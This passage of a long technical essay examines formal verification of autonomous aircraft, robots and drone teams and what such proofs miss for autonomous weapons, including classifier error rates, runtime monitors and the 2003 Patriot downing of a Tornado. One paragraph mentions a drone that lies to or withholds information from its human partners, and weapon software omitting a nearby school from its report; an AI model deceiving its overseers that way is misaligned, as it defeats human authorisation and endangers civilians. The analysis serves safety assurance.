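The translated rule specifies neither a right turn nor a distance. It also sets no deadline, so an agent that changed phase after the collision would satisfy it. Webster and colleagues argue that the translation is adequate because the Executive can only change phase, and the planner and flight controls handle the rest. That is true of their design, but it means the proof covers only a small part of each rule. A weapons contractor could reduce "all feasible precautions" to "enters precaution mode" in the same way.

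The aircraft must also stop pursuing its mission once the mission is complete. Webster and colleagues note that this would be almost too obvious to tell a human pilot. A weapon needs a similar rule to stop it from attacking a target it has already destroyed.

#### Putting distances into the model

One rule forbids flying within 500 feet of a person, vessel, vehicle or structure, and Webster and colleagues also applied it to other aircraft. To check it with actual distances, they added a simple physical model in which a single aircraft approaches head-on. They varied the range of the detection sensor from about 16,700 to 20,000 feet in steps of one metre. The Executive kept the two aircraft at least 500 feet apart in all 1,001 cases.

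With a sensor range of 20,000 feet, the model gave a minimum separation of 1,129 feet and the flight simulator gave 820. The main cause of the difference seemed to be that aircraft in the model turned instantly. A realistic rate of turn reduced the model's figure to 929 feet, and the rule still passed at every sensor range.

Both versions of the model were too optimistic. The remaining error of 109 feet did no harm here because the margin was larger, but in a tighter case a model with the same error would pass an aircraft that came within 400 feet of another.

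More physical detail can also make a check less thorough. If a sensor reports only "intruder" or "no intruder", the checker can try both values at every step. In a detailed simulation, an intruder may never come close enough to trigger the sensor, so the checker would never reach the avoidance plan. Webster and colleagues recommend using several models with different levels of detail.

#### A bug that test flights missed

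One airmanship property required the Executive to eventually delete every belief about its fuel level. AJPF found a violation after 5 minutes and 41 seconds. The Executive received fuel readings at three stages of a flight but deleted them at only two, so it could hold two different beliefs about its fuel and approve a route based on the wrong one. The problem had never appeared in simulated test flights because the aircraft always had plenty of fuel.

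The repair added one deed to one plan. Checking the repaired program took almost two hours, because AJPF now had to explore the whole state space instead of stopping at the first fault. It covered 365 new states, at about 20 seconds per state. Each state includes the agent's full memory, and reaching the next one can take millions of machine instructions, so state counts from AJPF and Spin are not comparable.

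For a weapons engineer, this is the paper's most useful result. A decision layer that keeps an old "area clear" belief alongside a new "civilians present" one would have the same kind of bug. A verifier can check for this bug without any information about the classifier.

### Choosing the least serious violation

*Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) deals with situations in which every option breaks a rule. Its aircraft agent normally follows plans that comply with the Rules of the Air. If no plan applies, or the ones it has tried have failed, the agent asks a planner for new options. Each option comes with a list of the concerns it might violate, ranked by number, with higher numbers for more serious violations.

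In one scenario, the aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up on a runway:

| Option | Possible harm | Ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | Damage to the aircraft and the runway lights | 1, 2 |
| Turn right | Damage to the aircraft, collision with a person | 1, 3 |
| Continue straight on | Collision with a crewed aircraft | 4 |

The agent compares the most serious violations first and works down the list if those are equal, so it turns left. In a second scenario, the aircraft is low on fuel. Landing on an empty public road or in a field with power lines risks damage of rank 4, but landing in the field also risks a violation of rank 3, so the agent chooses the road.

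The team verified a third scenario, in which another aircraft flies straight at the drone and copies its evasive turns. The required right turn has already failed, and the planner offers a left turn, which breaks the turn-right rule, an emergency landing, which might violate three other concerns, and a return to base, which risks a collision with an aircraft. AJPF let the other aircraft appear or vanish at any time, so it explored every order in which the plans could succeed or fail. It proved four properties, one for each concern, which together establish that if the chosen plan violates a concern, every untried plan violates one at least as serious. Each proof took between 21 and 25 seconds and explored 54 states.

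The four properties are slightly weaker than the selection rule. If the left turn has failed, the remaining options are the emergency landing and the return to base, and both risk a collision with an aircraft. The emergency landing also risks two lesser violations, so the agent should return to base. But an agent that chose the emergency landing would still satisfy all four properties. According to the paper, more properties of this kind can establish that the agent always picks the best option.

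The proof also doesn't check the planner's lists, which the programmers wrote by hand for each scenario in the prototype. If a list omits the people in a field, the agent may land there and still satisfy every property the team proved. In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) are careful to claim only that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs".

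The 2013 program has the missing-evidence trap too. Its aircraft concludes that all is well unless it believes that its brakes have failed completely, so it would reach the same conclusion if the brake sensor were dead.

The published program for the brake failure also lists the ranks in reverse, with 4 for damage to the drone and 1 for hitting a crewed aircraft. By the paper's definition, an agent with those ranks would continue straight towards the crewed aircraft. This may be only a misprint, since the paper reports that the agent turned left. But a property that took its ranks from the same faulty table would pass, so a verifier should write down the intended order independently.

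### Two humans and a hole

The third experiment started from the Winfield group's work with physical robots. In that work, a robot headed for its target while trying to keep stand-ins for humans out of a hole. It could move towards a "human" so that the human's collision avoidance would turn it away. This worked every time with one human, but with two, the robot saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%.

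For *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield rebuilt the scenario on a 5-by-5 grid with a hole in the middle. The robot could move to any square in one step, and each human had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. A consequence engine predicted the result of each possible robot move and kept the moves whose predicted results were least harmful to humans. The robot then chose the remaining move that brought it closest to its target.

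AJPF proved that the robot always reached its target. It could not prove that the humans never fell into the hole, because they sometimes did when the hole lay between them and the robot, leaving no safe straight path. The team then proved the weaker result that, for each human, if the robot believes the human is in danger and believes it has a safe path to the human, it never comes to believe that the human has fallen into the hole.

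This result is surprising because a robot that finds both humans in danger at once should be able to save only one. The property held because of the layout. The robot always moved first to a far corner, and whenever both humans moved together, the hole ended up between the robot and the second human. The robot then couldn't reach that human, so the property didn't apply. According to the paper, the outcome would have been different if the robot had chosen at random between equally good first moves.

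The printed formula is weaker still. Its brackets apply "always" only to the condition, so it constrains the robot only if a human is in danger and reachable at every moment. No human is in danger at the start, so the formula is true whatever the robot does. The text describes the stronger property, and the error may be only a misprint. A vacuity check would catch it.

PRISM, the probabilistic model checker, then calculated the probability that each human would fall, which was 0 for the first and 0.71875 for the second. So at least one human always escaped in the model, and both escaped in about 28% of cases. With the physical robots, the figures were 58% and 9%, so PRISM's results predicted the robots' performance poorly, though they were exact for the model. The paper attributes the difference mainly to the crude grid, where the robot can cross the whole area in one step, and to the way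 the humans move.

The team also checked the engine without a grid. They gave it four abstract actions and let each have any combination of four bad outcomes, which makes 65,536 cases. Using AJPF, they proved that the engine picks an action it predicts will put a human in the hole only if it predicts the same for every other action. This result doesn't depend on any layout, but the engine looks only one action ahead, so it can choose a harmless move that leaves only harmful ones afterwards.

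### An ethical layer on real robots

Bremner and colleagues wanted a closer link between the program they verified and the one that ran on a robot. They used two NAO robots, which are small humanoids, in a 3 by 2.5 metre arena with one object they designated dangerous and one they designated safe. The first robot had the ethical layer and the second stood in for a human.

The layer simulates each task the robot's controller suggests. If every task would let the human get too close to danger, a planner adds three points where the robot could block the human's path. A decision module then picks a task according to Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which put protecting humans first, obeying them second and protecting the robot itself third. Bremner and colleagues chose these laws as a familiar test case and accept that they have serious flaws. A recorder logs the beliefs, rules and comparisons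 behind each decision.

The robots behaved as intended in five kinds of demonstration, and the paper reports one trial of each. The robot intercepted the human even when it had an order to go elsewhere, and it walked up to the dangerous object when the human told it to.

For the proof, software translated the decision module's Python code into a form that AJPF could run. The three main properties correspond to the three laws. With two tasks to choose from, each proof took between 43 and 52 seconds and covered 1,192 states. The team stopped the three-task check after it had run for a week without finishing.

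The checker quickly found a case in which the robot never selects a task. It could assign any results to the comparisons between tasks, including circular ones. If task 1 beats task 2, task 2 beats task 3 and task 3 beats task 1, no task is best and the robot selects nothing. Bremner and colleagues ruled this out by assuming that the comparisons are consistent. The checker then proved in about three days that the robot eventually selects a task. The other three proofs took 64 to 76 hours each and covered 1,708,076 states, about 1,400 times as many as with two tasks.

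Bremner and colleagues argue that three tasks are enough because the planner adds three. But in their rescue demonstration, the module compared five tasks (the two objects and the three interception points). The result probably extends to five, since the module compares tasks in pairs, but they didn't verify that with the model checker.

The checker also treats the outcome of each comparison as an input, so the proofs don't cover the distances and thresholds that decide which task is safer. The paper defines "safer" the wrong way round, so the task that leaves the human closer to danger counts as safer. The program must have been correct, because the robot protected the human, but a program that used the paper's definition would pass the same checks. In a weapon, a system could therefore be proved to minimise civilian harm when its code does the opposite.

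To address some of these problems, Bremner and colleagues recommend building a model checker for Python, so that nobody has to rely on a translation. They also describe a method that generates both the checker's environment and a runtime monitor from one set of assumptions.

### Teams of people and drones

The agents described so far worked without a human partner. *Engineering Responsible And Explainable Models In Human-Agent Collectives* (2023) describes mixed teams of people and drones that search a disaster area for casualties and resources. It uses MCMAS, a model checker for multi-agent systems, to check a model of the team rather than the drones' software. Its largest example has two teams with 11 agents in total.

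The study covers dilemmas about safety, ethics and the division of control between people and machines. In its introductory example, a drone above a football match is about to run out of power. It can crash into the stadium or climb and hit a small passenger aircraft. The approach draws on utilitarianism and "do no harm", which can give different answers here. A utilitarian rule would require the crash with fewer expected casualties, while a strict ban on harm would forbid both. Somebody has to choose the principle before a model checker can show which option it allows.

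The control dilemmas, which include a drone that lies to its human partners or withholds information from them, are closer to the problems that autonomous weapons raise. Many designs rely on an operator's authorisation, and the operator usually sees only what the machine reports. A proof that the weapon fires only with permission gives much less assurance if the software can leave a school next to the target out of its report. The study also uses counterexamples to explain to engineers why the model forbids an action, which could help a reviewer who does not read logic.

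### Naval missions with a finite number of paths

Don Brutzman, Duane Davis, Robert McGhee and colleagues at the US Naval Postgraduate School took a different approach for maritime robots. They restrict the mission plan to a finite number of paths, so people can list and examine every path before the robot leaves. Humans write and supervise the mission, and the robot cannot invent new plans.

Suppose a patrol has four tasks: go to an area, search it, identify any vessel and report. If each task can only succeed or fail, each outcome leads to a fixed next step and no task repeats, there are at most 2⁴ = 16 paths. A commander can read all of them in a few minutes without knowing any temporal logic. With ten tasks the maximum is 1,024 paths, and a computer would have to check most of them.

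This makes the evidence much easier to judge than a proof about a BDI agent, which can combine its plans in ways nobody wrote out. But the robot cannot respond sensibly to an event the plan leaves out. The list of paths also treats each task as a single step. If the robot mistakes a fishing boat for a warship and "identify the vessel" reports success, the mission continues along a path the commander approved.

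### None of the verified agents was armed

None of the aircraft, robots or teams in the five sets of experiments carried a weapon, even in simulation. The 2013 aircraft paper explicitly assumes that its agent operates only in civilian contexts. The Naval Postgraduate School's approach is closer in purpose, because its designers also had robots capable of lethal force in mind. Newer work on checking ethical rules still deals with civilian tasks. Ghosh and Smith's 2025 study is about an aircraft's take-off, and Calinescu and colleagues' main example in 2026 is a care robot.

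The scenario closest to combat comes from a different line of research. Bremner and colleagues mention that Selmer Bringsjord's group programmed a NAO robot to guard a prisoner of war. When the prisoner attacks, the robot must choose whether to strike back. Bringsjord's group wants the operating system to detect and prevent such conflicts between the robot's goals and its obligations.

The method would work for a weapon, because AJPF can check a plan called "fire" in the same way as one called "turn left". But the properties would have to change. In the 2013 policy, the most serious concern is harm to people. A weapon's policy would have to distinguish civilians from lawful targets, so the label on each plan would depend on the classifier.

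The 2013 properties also allow an agent to choose a terrible plan if every other untried plan is at least as bad. A weapon's designers would have to make sure that holding fire is always an option, and the verifier would have to prove that no failed attempt ever removes it.

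## Adding classifier errors to the model

The proofs about aircraft, robots and drones cover what an agent does with the information it receives. To estimate how often a weapon would hit civilians, a verifier also has to model how often that information is wrong.

### An assumption that no real classifier meets

In 1997 the computer scientists Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson published a general scheme for arguments of this kind. What engineers know about the world, K, together with the specification of the machine, S, must be enough to prove the requirement, R:

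K, S ⊢ R

The requirement describes the world, while the specification mentions only what the machine can detect or control. For the toy weapon with five inputs, the parts are:

- S: G (fires at x → believes hostile(x))
- K: G (believes hostile(x) → hostile(x))
- R: G (fires at x → hostile(x))

R follows from S and K in one step. S is rule 2 of the toy weapon, and a model checker can prove it. K is the perception assumption that whatever the classifier labels hostile really is hostile. No check of the decision layer can prove K, because K is about the classifier and the world.

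"Always" covers every label the classifier ever gives, so a single civilian vehicle labelled hostile makes K false. Suppose each civilian vehicle independently has a 2% chance of being labelled hostile. The chance that the classifier labels none of 950 civilian vehicles hostile is then about 1 in 200 million. The argument from S and K to R is still valid, but if K is false, it gives no reason to believe R.

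The repaired toy weapon fires only if its conditions hold at two ticks in a row, so it needs a weaker assumption, that no civilian vehicle gets the label "hostile" at two consecutive ticks. But a classifier that makes errors will probably make two in a row eventually. The practical alternative is to replace the assumption with measured error rates and accept a probability as the conclusion.

### What a 2% error rate does

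Suppose 1,000 vehicles pass through the mission area and 50 of them are hostile. The classifier labels 95% of the hostile vehicles and 2% of the civilian ones as hostile. These numbers are illustrative. For simplicity, assume that the weapon's other four conditions always hold and that it fires at most once at each vehicle.

A controller that needs only one hostile label and looks at each vehicle once engages an average of 47.5 hostile vehicles and 19 civilian ones. So 29% of the vehicles it engages are civilian, although it never breaks rule 2 and the classifier is right about 98% of the time.

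The share is this high because civilian vehicles far outnumber hostile ones. If only 5 of the 1,000 vehicles were hostile, 81% of the engagements would hit civilians with the same classifier. Testers cannot get this share from a confusion matrix alone, because they decide how many hostile vehicles to include in the test. Someone has to estimate the mix of vehicles in the mission area separately.

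The repaired design requires two hostile labels in a row. How much this helps depends on how the second label relates to the first:

| Second look | Civilian vehicles engaged | Hostile vehicles engaged | Civilian share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (one label is enough) | 19 | 47.5 | 29% |
| Independent of the first | 0.4 | 45.1 | 0.8% |
| Repeats the first half the time | 9.7 | 46.3 | 17% |
| Always repeats the first | 19 | 47.5 | 29% |

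In the second row, a civilian vehicle gets two hostile labels with probability 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004. In the third row, the second label copies the first with probability one half and is otherwise independent, so the probability is 0.02 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.02) = 0.0102, about 25 times as high.

A weapon that watches a vehicle for longer has more chances to misclassify it. Over ten independent looks, 18% of civilian vehicles get at least one hostile label. A controller that fired after the first hostile label would engage about 174 civilian vehicles and practically all 50 hostile ones, so 78% of its engagements would be against civilian vehicles. Only about 0.35% of civilian vehicles, or about three, get two hostile labels in a row.

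Over ten looks, partial repetition of labels is worse than complete repetition. The 0.35% becomes 5% if each label copies the previous one half the time, but only 2% if the labels never change, because a vehicle labeled correctly at the start keeps that label.

Requiring a second label changes only the rules, but it can prevent nearly all of the expected harm or none of it, depending on whether the classifier repeats its mistakes. The 2% error rate does not show how often it repeats them, so testers have to measure that separately, using sequences of images of the same vehicle.

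### From a confusion matrix to a Markov chain

Probabilistic model checkers such as PRISM can do these calculations for systems that are too complicated to work out by hand. They often use a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each transition depends only on the current state. With independent labels, a civilian vehicle facing the repaired toy weapon needs just three states:

| Current state | After a hostile label (0.02) | After a civilian label (0.98) |
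|---|---|---|
| No permission stored | Permission stored | No permission stored |
| Permission stored | Weapon has fired | No permission stored |
| Weapon has fired | Weapon has fired | Weapon has fired |

The verifier then enters a question in probabilistic temporal logic:

P=? [F≤10 fired]

This formula gives the probability that the weapon fires within ten ticks, which is the same 0.35%. Because the formula describes a real event, the result is about the world as well as the weapon's beliefs.

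The verifier calculates the probabilities from the confusion matrix by dividing each entry by the total for its true class. In the earlier example matrix, the classifier labeled 16 of 800 civilian vehicles "hostile", which gives a probability of 0.02.

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centreline of a taxiway. A 24-layer neural network called TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's position and heading from camera images. The researchers tested it on 11,108 images. Of the 7,035 images in which the aircraft was pointing straight ahead, the network classified 4,748 correctly, 2,139 as turned to one side and 148 as turned to the other. In the Markov chain, these three estimates therefore have probabilities of 0.675, 0.304 and 0.021.

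At each step, the model draws an estimate, the controller uses it to steer, and the aircraft moves. PRISM calculated the probability that the aircraft would leave the taxiway or turn by more than 35 degrees. A check over 30 steps took less than 0.1 seconds. The size of the perception model depends on the number of possible estimates, not the size of the network, so the method would also work for a much larger network.

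They also tried a guard that uses activity in the network's last layers to reject images the network is likely to get wrong. After a rejection the aircraft takes another image, and after a set number of rejections in a row it aborts. The guard accepted 82.1% of the images. On those, the network got the heading right 76% of the time, compared with 70% on all images, and the calculated probability of an accident fell.

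A weapon could use such a guard too, but the model treats the images as independent, which gives three rejections in a row a probability of under 1%. In reality, low sun could spoil every image for several minutes, so the aircraft might abort much more often than the model predicts.

#### A correct controller that rarely stops

*Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) shows how badly a correct controller can perform with poor labels. Its simulated car must stop beside a certain stretch of pavement if a pedestrian is there, and must not stop there otherwise. At each step the car receives one of three labels, "pedestrian", "object" or "empty", and takes it as true. In one of the paper's confusion matrices, the classifier labels a pedestrian correctly 10 times out of 15, as "object"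 twice and as "empty" three times.

Classifier errors differ in their effects. The car slows down for objects, so mistaking a distant pedestrian for an object can be harmless, but mistaking the pedestrian for empty pavement makes the car speed up.

To stop for this pedestrian, a car that starts at the highest speed needs its classifier to output "pedestrian" or "object" at nine steps in a row and then "pedestrian" at the tenth. The probability of this is (12/15)⁹ × 10/15, or about 0.089. (The paper prints 0.895, which looks like a misplaced decimal point.) So a controller built to be correct when every label is right would stop only about one time in eleven.

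Badithela and colleagues also varied precision, the share of "pedestrian" labels that are right, and recall, the share of pedestrians who get that label. Raising recall while lowering precision made the car stop more often for pedestrians, but also more often when no pedestrian was there, so no setting was best for both requirements. A weapon's confidence threshold involves the same trade-off, because raising it protects civilians but lets more hostile vehicles go.

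#### Agents with several plans

A BDI agent needs a larger model. *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (Izzo, Qu and Veres, 2018) describes a simplified kind of agent whose program a compiler can translate into a PRISM model. The programmer has to supply probabilities for everything the agent might perceive and for the results of its actions.

If one event can trigger several plans, the model leaves the choice between them open, and PRISM calculates the lowest and highest probability of an outcome over all possible choices. A reviewer assessing a weapon should ask for the highest probability of hitting a civilian, since the lowest might depend on choices the program never makes.

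### Designing the rules around the errors

Error rates can also help engineers design the controller. *Discrete-Event Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2022) presents DeepDECS, a method that starts from a model with perfect perception. It then adds the classifier's label as a separate variable, with probabilities from the confusion matrix. The controller receives only that label, but the model still includes the true value, so a model checker can calculate the probability of a real collision. A search program then looks for controllers that meet the requirements, such as a probability of at least 0.75 of finishing a mission without a collision.

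The controller also receives the results of automatic checks on each label. One check tests whether the confidence score passes a calibrated threshold, and another whether small changes to the image could change the label. Each combination of results has its own confusion matrix, so two checks require four matrices.

Suppose the one-label weapon from the example may fire only if a hostile label passes such a check, and that 90% of correct hostile labels pass but only 25% of wrong ones do. The weapon then engages about 43 hostile vehicles and 5 civilian ones, so the civilian share of engagements falls from 29% to 10%.

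Calinescu and colleagues prove that adding a check never makes the best available controller worse, since the controller can ignore the result. The proof assumes that the matrices are accurate, but each additional check divides the test images into smaller groups, which makes each matrix less reliable.

They also prove that if members of two classes can get the same label with the same check results, a controller with perfect perception can meet infinitely many sets of requirements that a controller with this classifier cannot. For a weapon, one such requirement is "Engage every hostile vehicle and no civilian one." If a farm truck and a rocket launcher produce the same inputs, every controller has to treat them alike.

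DeepDECS was tested only in simulation, on a mobile robot and a system that keeps drivers attentive. The team assumed that the robot's collisions would not be catastrophic, so a limit on their probability is a natural requirement. For a weapon, someone would have to choose a limit on the probability of hitting civilians. Technical standards offer little help with that choice. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, reviewed standards for several kinds of autonomous system and found that most contain little, if anything, about uncertainty.

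### When the measured rates are wrong

A probabilistic model checker can calculate an answer to many decimal places even when the rates it uses are wrong in the first digit. The rates can be wrong partly because they are estimated from a limited number of test images. None of the 398 test images from the far left of the taxiway made TaxiNet place the aircraft right of the centreline, so the Markov chain gives this mistake a probability of zero. The true rate could be as high as about 0.75% (the upper limit at 95% confidence).

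Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore also calculated confidence intervals, ranges that probably contain the true probability of an accident. But they left out transitions that never occurred in their data, and the calculation covered only four time steps within a two-hour limit.

Showing that an error is rare takes a very large test. To show with 95% confidence that at most 0.04% of civilian vehicles get two hostile labels in a row, a tester would need to test about 7,500 different civilian vehicles without a failure. More images of the same vehicles would not count toward that total.

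#### Images that resemble each other

A Markov chain built from a confusion matrix in the usual way draws a label independently at every step, as the TaxiNet model does. But two video frames taken 20 milliseconds apart show the same vehicle from almost the same angle in the same light, so if the first label is wrong, the second probably is too.

A designer could require the second label to come from a different angle or a different type of sensor. This should reduce repeated errors, but testers would still have to measure how many remain. They can include the result in the Markov chain by making the probability of each label depend on the previous one.

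#### Changed conditions

An average error rate can hide large differences between conditions. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, divided the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones. The network got the heading right in 91.25% of the bright images and 53.87% of the dark ones. They then calculated the worst-case probability that the aircraft would stray too far from the centreline over 40 steps, if it was at least 90% likely to start there and point straight ahead:

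| Light | Probability of error |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| One matrix for all images | 30.7% |

The combined matrix gives a figure ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for the dark. The type of error also changed with the lighting. In dark images of a centred aircraft pointing straight ahead, the network misclassified the aircraft as turned to one particular side more often than it classified it correctly, so two wrong estimates in the dark are likely to be wrong in the same direction.

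Because nobody knows in advance how the light will change during a mission, Watson and colleagues prove a limit that holds for any order of conditions. If each stretch of the journey has an error probability of at most ε, the probability of an error over k stretches is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. With ε = 1% and ten stretches, the limit is 9.6%. Each stretch must also leave the aircraft in a situation from which the error probability of the next stretch is still at most ε. The limit covers only tested conditions, so an aircraft in fog would need a matrix for fog.

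Changing light also causes repeated errors. Suppose the example's 2% error rate is an average of 0.5% in daylight, when the weapon sees 80% of the vehicles, and 8% at dusk, when it sees the rest. Even if errors are independent within each condition, the chance of two wrong labels is 0.13%, more than three times the 0.04% calculated from the average, because both looks at a vehicle happen in the same light. At dusk alone, 12% of engagements would hit civilians despite the two-label rule, compared with 0.8% in the first calculation.

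#### An enemy who chooses the inputs

Measured error rates also apply only when nobody is trying to cause errors. If an enemy finds a paint pattern that causes errors, the classifier may mislabel every vehicle with that pattern, whatever its average error rate. Enemies would usually want their own vehicles to look civilian so that the weapon doesn't fire on them. But they might also provoke attacks on civilians to discredit the side using the weapon.

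A verifier can model such an enemy by letting the label take any value at any time, as in the original check of the toy weapon. If the other conditions hold, the highest probability of firing at a civilian vehicle is then 1. To get a lower number, the verifier has to assume limits on what the enemy can do, which a confusion matrix from ordinary test images doesn't measure.

#### Scores that are not probabilities

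Some designs, including Arkin's governor, use a confidence score instead of a measured rate. Engineers can calibrate the score so that about 93% of the labels with a score of 0.93 are correct.

Calibration can fail when the weapon moves to a new area. Suppose engineers calibrated the score on images in which 20% of the vehicles were hostile, and the weapon operates where only 5% are. Even if both kinds of vehicle look the same as they did in the calibration images, a vehicle with a score of 0.93 now has a probability of only about 0.74 of being hostile. By Bayes' rule, the odds fall from about 13 to 1 to about 2.8 to 1. With a threshold of 0.90, the weapon would still treat the vehicle as hostile.

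### Monitors for the assumptions

A monitor can detect some of these failures while the weapon is operating. In 2018, Angelo Ferrando, Louise Dennis and colleagues developed a method for producing such a monitor, which Bremner and colleagues describe. If the system receives inputs that the proof's assumptions exclude, the monitor reports that the proof no longer covers the situation.

Monitoring would work well for the bad assumption that no abort arrives while the toy weapon has permission stored. The first abort to arrive during that time would trigger the monitor, although the monitor would have to act within the same tick to stop the shot. The perception assumption is harder to monitor because the monitor would have to compare the label with the vehicle's true class, and a weapon with access to the true class would not need the classifier.

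Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) avoid this problem for the aircraft in a second paper on TaxiNet, *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*. They let the network's estimates take any value, however wrong. An algorithm then works backwards from the unsafe states to find the weakest assumption that keeps the aircraft safe, which excludes no more behaviour than necessary. One version of the assumption refers only to the estimates, so a monitor can check it without knowing the aircraft's true position.

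In the simplest model there are nine possible estimates, and three of them make the controller steer straight ahead. The aircraft starts on the centreline, pointing straight, so all three are safe there even though two are wrong. The monitor for this model has seven states. PRISM confirmed that the model with the monitor never broke either safety property. But the probability that the network would violate the assumption at some point approached 1 as the journey got longer, so the monitor would eventually have to intervene.

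This works because the aircraft starts from a known position and the model predicts how each steering command will change it. A weapon has no comparable information about a vehicle, which could still be civilian no matter how many times the classifier labels it hostile. The weakest assumption about labels that guarantees civilians' safety therefore excludes every sequence of labels that leads to a shot. A monitor that enforced this assumption would never let the weapon fire.

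A weapon's monitor can only look for signs that the classifier may be unreliable. It could block shots if the light, altitude or viewing angle falls outside the tested range, or if a vehicle's label keeps changing. It could also count how many vehicles are labelled "hostile" at first look. With the example's average rates, this should be about 67 of 1,000 vehicles, and with the dusk rates about 124. But among the first 100 vehicles, the expected counts are about 7 and 12, and a difference that small could easily be chance. By then, a weapon that needed only one "hostile" label to engage would already have engaged about 8 civilian vehicles at dusk.

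None of these monitors would detect the error if the classifier confidently and consistently labeled a farm truck as a rocket launcher in good light and from a normal angle. A second sensor or a human observer might detect it, unless they misidentify the truck too. Otherwise, people may discover the error only after the attack. Arkin's ethical adaptor acts after an attack, so it can restrict later attacks but cannot prevent the first mistake.

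## How much a proof of the rules is worth when the classifier is unverified

If testers have measured the classifier's error rates in the conditions where the weapon will operate, a verifier can combine those rates with a proof of the rules to estimate the harm. Without those measurements, the verifier has only the proof. Critics think it covers the easy part of the problem and assumes the rest. Defenders think it does a limited job that testing cannot do.

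Two accidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, in which American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, provide some evidence on this dispute. Official inquiries examined how the rules, classification, equipment and crews contributed.

### The part that the proof assumes

In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012), the roboticist Noel Sharkey calls Arkin's ethical governor a "back-end system". It has no sensors of its own and depends entirely on information from systems that others have yet to develop. Arkin's team acknowledged this in 2009, calling accurate target discrimination "a major assumption of this research".

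Noel Sharkey argues that robots lack most of what the principle of distinction requires, including adequate perception. In 2012, he wrote that sensors might reveal that something is a human but not much else. Image recognition has improved greatly since then, so this part of his argument is now weaker.

His second problem, which is less dated than the first, is that the law contains no definition of a civilian that a programmer could use. The 1949 Geneva Convention relies on common sense, and Additional Protocol I of 1977 defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant. More training images do not solve this, because the people who label them need a definition too.

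He also thinks robots lack the common sense and battlefield awareness to interpret what they see. He suspects that human-level discrimination may be computationally intractable, though he accepts he could be wrong. The ICRC's objection to delegating the legal judgement would apply even to a classifier that never made a mistake.

These arguments show that a proof of the rules cannot establish that a weapon respects distinction. The proof may still have value, depending on how many dangerous faults lie in the part of the system it covers.

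### What the proof rules out

A successful check shows that, within its model, the decision layer never permits a shot that its own facts and rules forbid. Human soldiers, by contrast, sometimes break rules knowingly. Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, cites a US Army survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq in which about 10% reported mistreating noncombatants and just under 10% said their unit modified the rules of engagement to accomplish its mission.

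These figures support explicit rules more than they support proofs, because an unverified program would not take revenge either. Checking the program removes other faults, such as a permission that stays in force too long or a missing "not".

The proof can also help investigators after an accident. If they know that the program follows its rules, and they have a log of the facts it received, they can concentrate on the inputs. But they still have to examine the rules, because the proof doesn't show that the rules are good.

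Luckcuck adds that a system's architecture can stop a failure in a learned component from affecting the system's overall behaviour. For example, the zone rule in the toy weapon with five inputs protects a mislabelled truck outside the mission area, but not one inside it.

### The Tornado

On 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado that was returning to its base, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. It used programmed criteria, not a neural network, and these criteria covered the object's flight profile and whether it replied to an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically.

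The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found several contributing causes:

| Cause | Finding | Could a check of the rule logic have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | The system labelled an aircraft as a missile | No, because the check takes the label as given |
| Classification criteria | They covered missiles from around the world instead of the known Iraqi threat | Yes, if the model included the criteria and friendly flight paths |
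| Rules of engagement | They did not protect a friendly aircraft with the wrong label | Yes, if someone asked what protects an aircraft that does not reply |
| Identification equipment | The Tornado's IFF had a fault, and the battery lacked the codes for one IFF mode | It could not find the fault, but could show how much depended on a reply |
| Communications equipment | It was still on its way from the US, so the battery had a poor picture of the airspace | No |
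| Crew procedure | The crew obeyed the rules, but its training emphasised speed and trust in the system | No |

The criteria are the most interesting case. The Tornado followed the published speeds and heights for a return to its base, and it met the missile criteria when it began to descend. So one document told pilots how to fly home, and the Patriot's criteria treated that flight path as an attack unless the aircraft answered. A solver could have searched for a flight that satisfied both:

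follows_return_procedure(x) ∧ meets_missile_criteria(x)

Such a search would probably have succeeded. A senior Royal Air Force source told FlightGlobal that many coalition aircraft could meet the Patriot's criteria. But somebody would have had to compare those criteria with the return procedures, which the inquiry found did not take account of the Patriot batteries' positions. A neural network would make the search much harder, because it has no written criteria to compare.

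The rules also contained the missing-evidence trap, because the system counted a missing reply as evidence that an aircraft was hostile. The battery could not recognise a friend by Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used, because it had not loaded the codes. A vacuity check on a model that included this fact could show that the Mode 1 reply made no difference to the decision. The battery's equipment for Mode 4, the encrypted form, was working, and the inquiry concluded that a Mode 4 reply from the Tornado would have prevented the engagement.

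If the model allows the aircraft's reply to fail, a model checker would produce a counterexample in which the crew may fire at a friendly aircraft. A checker can always find such a case when the identification is allowed to be wrong, so the counterexample is useful for showing how little has to go wrong. In this case, a silent transponder and an ordinary descent were enough.

Caplin (2004), then a British defence minister, told Parliament that the battery misidentified the Tornado while following its self-defence rules. The American inquiry put more emphasis on the IFF failure. According to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), the inquiry found no negligence by the battery's crew. So two people died even though the belief property "the crew fires only at what it believes is an attacking missile" held.

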